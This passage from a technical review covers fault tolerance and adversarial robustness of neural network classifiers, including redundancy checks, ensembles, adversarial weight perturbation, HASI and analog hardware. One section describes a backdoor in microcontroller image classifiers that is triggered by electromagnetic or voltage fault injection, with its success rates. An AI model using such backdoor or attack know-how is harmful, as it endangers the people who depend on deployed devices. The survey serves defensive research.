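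Simulations also cast doubt on the usual way of testing defences, by flipping one bit at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Other errors set values to zero or infinity. Chen and colleagues tested two to five simultaneous flips, and Ranger still cut classifier failures from 47.55% to 0.87%. But Ranger would not correct a value wrongly set to zero, because zero lies inside the normal range.

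Running every computation twice and comparing the results can reveal errors without having to guess what they look like. To save memory, many training systems discard a layer's intermediate results and compute them again later. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) uses this second computation as the duplicate and does the remaining duplicate work while the GPU would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 GPUs, full duplication added 3–14% overhead to training. A model in use has no such recomputation to reuse, so this saving does not carry over directly.

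Repeating a computation on the same GPU can miss a permanent defect, because the GPU may make the same mistake twice. Zheng and colleagues therefore compare results from different machines. After a suspicious event, their system gives two groups of GPUs the same data and compares short hashes of their results, which slows the run by about 3%. The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce exactly the same bits, so they first had to remove every source of variation, such as differences in the order in which GPUs add numbers. They report that the system has dealt with 40 incidents.

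### Deliberate faults in a small device

Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, attacked image classifiers on a microcontroller, a small chip used in household and industrial devices. The attacker must tamper with the model before deployment and later get close to the device. The tampered model behaves normally until a physical fault changes one byte of an intermediate result, and then it outputs the class the attacker chose.

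Electromagnetic pulses produced the required fault in 5.8–34.3% of attempts, depending on the target, and voltage disturbances did so in 32.2–100%. Whenever the fault occurred, the model gave the chosen class. The same fault had no effect on an untampered model. Since neither the input image nor the stored weights change during the attack, input filters and ECC cannot detect it. Weight signatures would not help either if the defender computed them after the tampering.

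Hommes and colleagues tested a randomised form of dual redundancy. To multiply 3 by 5, for example, the chip generates a random number such as 4 and computes (3 + 4) × 5 − 4 × 5 = 15. It then repeats the calculation with a different random number and compares the two results. The intermediate values differ between the runs, so one disturbance is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in both.

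They applied this idea to the step that copies the input image and tried 500 times to disturb it. The check raised an alarm in 21.4% of the attempts, and no single fault went undetected. Two faults that affect both runs in the same way would go undetected. Their equipment could not deliver two strong pulses close enough together to test this, but they note that other equipment can. A version of the check for the chip's main multiplication instruction replaces that instruction with ten. They estimate that it would make the whole network about ten times slower, which is far slower than running three ordinary copies.

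### Different networks as voters

Identical copies of a network share every adversarial example, so one defence is to have different networks vote. An early version, the specialists+1 ensemble, used 21 networks to classify handwritten digits. One recognised all ten digits, and each of the others handled only some, chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. Its designers expected that no altered image could fool all the relevant networks at once.

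In 2017, He and colleagues tested this by adding up the losses of all the networks that could vote for the attacker's chosen digit and searching for a modified image that lowered the total. They succeeded for every image they tried. Each time, all the relevant networks voted for the same wrong digit, so checking for disagreement among them would not have detected the attack. The changes had an average ℓ2 length of 2.50, which was 81% larger than for a single network but still small.

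The formula for triple redundancy gives the chance that two copies fail by coincidence, so it does not apply when an attacker searches for an image that makes both fail. Differences between the networks make this search harder, but it can still succeed.

This is partly because networks and detectors share weaknesses even when nobody attacks them jointly. In the three-detector combination that He and colleagues also broke, images made to fool one of the two trained detectors also fooled the other one 43% or 51% of the time, depending on which one was attacked. Images made to fool the density test fooled the trained detectors only 18% and 21% of the time. Despite this limited overlap, combining the three detectors added little protection.

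*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are too few. It trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. It observes that different alterations work against different attacks, so a large and varied group should cover more of them. This argument is reasonable against an attacker who picks one standard attack, but it does not address the joint search that He and colleagues used. The thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated in 2020 included ensembles, one of them made up of networks trained to differ from each other.

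## Networks exposed to both kinds of attack

Nearly all the tests so far expose a network to one threat at a time. A device in the field can face both, and training that strengthens its network against one may weaken it against the other. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, August 2026) tests whether adversarial training has this effect.

### Adversarial training and missing weights

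Dangarikar and Merkel used a network with three convolutional layers and an output layer to classify MNIST digits. They trained one version normally for ten epochs and another for five more epochs on a mixture of ordinary and attacked digits, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then simulated weights stuck at zero, a common memory defect, by zeroing randomly chosen weights in steps of 10%, up to 80%.

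Without faults, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.35% of unaltered digits and 91.17% of digits altered by PGD. With 40% of the weights at zero, these figures fell to 70.41% and 60.47%, and with 80% at zero the network did little better than guessing. Its clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than the normal network's, and the gap became clear above a 20% fault rate.

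The averages at middle fault rates are unreliable because they come from only five runs. At 40% faults, clean accuracy had a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 31.1 points, so at least one run fell below 40% and at least one stayed above 80%. A 95% confidence interval for the mean would extend about 39 points in each direction. Dangarikar and Merkel treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size. The extra five epochs of training may also account for part of the difference between the two networks.

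They also pruned some of the networks, removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. Clean accuracy was 98.33% after pruning 80% of the weights, but 11.80% after random faults in 80% of the weights. The proportion lost was the same, so the damage depends on which weights are lost and whether the network is retrained. Pruned networks were not consistently more sensitive to later faults.

All of these faults were random, and each was fairly mild. Zeroing a weight changes it by no more than its own size, usually far less than flipping its top bit does, and RADAR uses zeroing as a repair. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a dozen targeted bit flips would do to an adversarially trained network.

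### Attacking the image and the weights together

Dangarikar and Merkel cite an earlier study of fully connected networks, *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). Tsai, Hsu and colleagues trained four-layer MNIST classifiers, then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter the image and the weights at the same time, changing each pixel value by up to ε_x and each weight by up to ε_w. A network adversarially trained on images resisted weight changes less well than a normally trained network. A network trained to resist weight changes was only slightly better than a normal one against altered images.

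They also derived a limit on the damage. If the attacker changes the image and the weights of the second layer, the error in any one of that layer's outputs is at most

ε_w · S + ε_x · A · (B + d · ε_w)

Suppose the first layer's outputs for the original image sum to S = 20. The largest sums of absolute weights leading into a single unit are A = 5 in the first layer and B = 2 in the second, and each second-layer unit has d = 100 inputs. If each pixel can change by up to ε_x = 0.1 and each second-layer weight by up to ε_w = 0.01, changing only the weights gives an error of at most 0.2, and changing only the image gives at most 1.0. Changing both gives up to 1.7, because the altered weights also amplify the error from the altered image. Later layers can multiply the error by their own weight sums, so keeping those sums small limits the effect of both attacks.

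Tsai and colleagues turned these limits into penalties on the training loss. Adversarial training with the weight penalty scored about 24% higher than adversarial training alone. This score combines accuracy over many pairs of ε_x and ε_w, so it does not show whether resistance to either attack alone got worse. Unlike bit flips, the weight attack makes small changes to every weight.

### Does the decision boundary explain the loss?

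Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training images, and that faults push it back. They call this hypothesis unconfirmed, and it does not fit their results very well. A more distant boundary should give unaltered images more protection from faults, so accuracy under attack should fall well before clean accuracy does. Instead, between 0% and 40% faults, clean accuracy fell by 28 points and PGD accuracy by 31. The hypothesis could still hold if the same faults move the boundary much further in an adversarially trained network, but that greater movement would then need an explanation.

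A more likely cause is that the network's calculations are more sensitive to errors in the weights. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) simulated CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on analog hardware. This hardware stores weights as conductances, applies inputs as voltages and adds up the resulting currents, with small errors throughout. On two designs, normal networks lost an average of 3.4 and 6.4 points of clean accuracy, while adversarially trained ones lost 6.2 and 10.3. The adversarially trained networks also had larger errors relative to the signal in their later layers.

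Tao and colleagues attribute this to a loss that rises more sharply around the trained weights. That would also explain the MNIST results, but Dangarikar and Merkel measured neither this sharpness nor the distance to the boundary.

### Perturbing weights during adversarial training

If adversarial training leaves the loss too sharp around the weights, training could also flatten it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced a method for this, AWP, with the objective

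min over w of max over v of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w + v), y) ], where ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in every layer l

Each training step perturbs the images with PGD, then shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss over the whole batch. It computes the usual update at the shifted weights, applies it, and then undoes the shift. Using a single step to find the shift makes training take about 8% longer.

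Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) was intended to improve robustness to adversarial inputs, not tolerance of hardware faults. After 200 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, a small CIFAR-10 network classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. As this gap widened during training, the loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. AWP narrowed the gap and raised accuracy under PGD attack at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. Stopping ordinary training early would have captured much of that gain, since its best accuracy at any point was 52.79%, compared with 55.39% with AWP.

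Tests with AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10 confirmed smaller improvements. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04%, while clean accuracy fell by half a point. With TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 53.08% to 56.17% and clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points.

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) varied the weight change permitted during training from an eighth of its usual size to eight times its usual size. Small changes somewhat improved accuracy under PGD, but large ones considerably reduced it. They conclude that robustness to weight changes and robustness to adversarial inputs do not improve each other, and that AWP works mainly by reducing overfitting. However, the experiment measured only robustness to inputs, so it does not show how much resistance to weight changes each network gained.

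Their own method perturbs the weights only for images with a low loss, which the network is most likely to memorise. On a WideResNet, it raised accuracy under PGD from AWP's 58.57% to 62.87%, but accuracy under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss rose only from 55.78% to 56.62%. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to PGD.

AWP's weight changes are also tiny compared with those from bit flips. A layer of 36,864 weights with a typical size of 0.02 has an ℓ2 norm of 3.84. With γ = 0.005, AWP can change the layer's weights by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.019. A single top-bit flip that moves a weight by 0.128 makes a change almost seven times as large. A network trained with AWP may tolerate faults better than other adversarially trained networks, but its results on altered images cannot show whether it does.

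### Training on random weight errors

Bit-error training uses random errors, and evidence that random weight changes help against adversarial inputs is mixed. In the AWP experiments, random weight noise hardly improved adversarially trained networks, and large amounts made them worse. Stutz and colleagues extended bit-error training to random errors in stored inputs and intermediate values, which limited the damage these errors caused, although no attacker chose them.

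Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging evidence in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*. They retrained a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with noise in its weights to prepare it for an analog chip. Attacks on the retrained network succeeded less often, even when it ran on ordinary digital hardware. This included the gradient-free Square Attack, so gradient masking cannot be the whole explanation. The result may differ from the AWP result because this network started without adversarial training and so had more room to improve. Neither experiment used bit errors, which can change a weight far more than this kind of noise.

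### HASI: switching off random weights

Some researchers deliberately add errors to the computation to detect adversarial inputs. *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) runs each image through the network once normally and once with randomly chosen weights switched off. It switches off more weights when the first answer is more confident, because attackers can produce images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. It then compares the two lists of class probabilities using the same distance measure as feature squeezing. HASI accepts the image if the distance is very small and rejects it if the distance is very large. For distances in between, it makes further noisy runs and uses the average.

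Across fourteen attack settings on ImageNet classifiers, HASI detected 86% of adversarial images with VGG16 and 88% with ResNet-50, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Feature squeezing detected 55% and 79%, with false-alarm rates of 6% and 3%. HASI's advantage was greatest against high-confidence attacks. Against one such attack on VGG16, it detected 78% of the images, while feature squeezing detected 4%. HASI took 1.6 to 2 times as long as the unprotected network on a specially designed accelerator, compared with up to 20 times on a GPU.

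Samavatian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about HASI. This attacker looks for an altered image whose class probabilities match those of an ordinary image from the target class, hoping that the two will also respond alike to noise. At the strongest setting, detection fell to 81% for VGG16 and 39% for ResNet-50. The changes to the images were clearly visible, with average ℓ2 lengths of about 42 and 47, equivalent to changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by roughly 27 and 31 brightness levels.

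The HASI paper reports no attack that averages over the defence's random choices, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. Its attacker matched the probabilities from the noise-free run. Averaging over noisy runs would instead target the detector's score directly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated a similar detector based on dropout, using a loss that covered many random versions of the network. HASI's reported detection rates against informed attackers may therefore be much too high.

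### Noise from the chip itself

HASI introduces errors by choosing which weights to drop, but running a chip at too low a voltage can also produce them. In *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) lower the supply voltage slightly below its safe limit, which also saves energy. On average, a single run at this voltage classified 50–55% of adversarial images correctly. Comparing that run with an error-free one detected 77% of adversarial images on DenseNet and 90% on VGG16.

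The errors differ from chip to chip but recur in the same places on any one chip. That makes it hard to prepare one attack for many devices, but someone who has a particular device could try to measure its errors. Majumdar and colleagues report that the defence withstood attackers who trained on a model with random errors or with a fixed distribution of errors. Their threat model covers attackers who supply images, but not those who tamper with the voltage of a chip that is already running close to failure.

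Analog hardware makes errors in normal operation. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a ResNet-20 on such hardware, with no other defence, in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The table gives the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent on their most error-prone design.

| Attack | Digital hardware | Analog, attacker unaware | Analog, attacker has the same hardware |
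|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD, 1/255 | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 |
| White-box PGD, 2/255 | 0.51 | 17.22 | 1.87 |
| PGD on substitute networks, 4/255 | 18.91 | 30.35 | 1.27 |

Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker used the same hardware. The analog network did much worse than the digital one in the last row. The simulation treats the errors as a fixed function of the inputs and weights, so an attacker has to learn that function rather than average over noise.

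Lammie and colleagues ran similar tests on a real IBM chip, whose errors do vary between runs. Attackers with full access estimated the chip's effective weights from many measured inputs and outputs. Their attacks worked better than ones prepared on a software model of the chip, but less well than attacks on a digital version. The chip's accuracy on clean inputs was 84.31%, about four points below the original network's. In simulations with the same loss of clean accuracy, errors that were set when the weights were stored and then stayed the same protected the network as well as errors that changed at every use. An attacker who has the chip can measure unchanging errors more easily. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as manufacturers make analog chips more accurate.

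Tao and colleagues combined analog hardware with adversarial training. The hardware added 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under PGD when the attack budget exceeded the one used in training. But their attackers did not know about the hardware, and Roy and colleagues had already shown that this knowledge matters a great deal.

### Combinations still to test

| Combination | What researchers have measured | What these results leave open |
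|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and weight faults | Random zeroing on MNIST, simulated analog errors on CIFAR | Targeted bit flips |
| Altered images and altered weights together | Small changes to every weight on MNIST | A few large changes, larger networks |
| AWP and weight faults | Sharpness of the loss around the weights | Zeroed weights and bit flips |
| Bit-error training and adversarial inputs | Random errors in stored inputs | Robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack |
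| HASI and adversarial inputs | One attack adapted to the detector | Attacks that average over the dropped weights |

The most important gap in the evidence on adversarially trained networks is how well they resist targeted bit flips. A simple test would be to train the same architecture normally and adversarially, store both versions in 8-bit form, and count the flips needed to ruin each. A joint test could then add PGD changes to the images. TBT and ProFlip already combine bit flips with a pattern in the image, and the calculation by Tsai and colleagues suggests that the two kinds of change can do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects.
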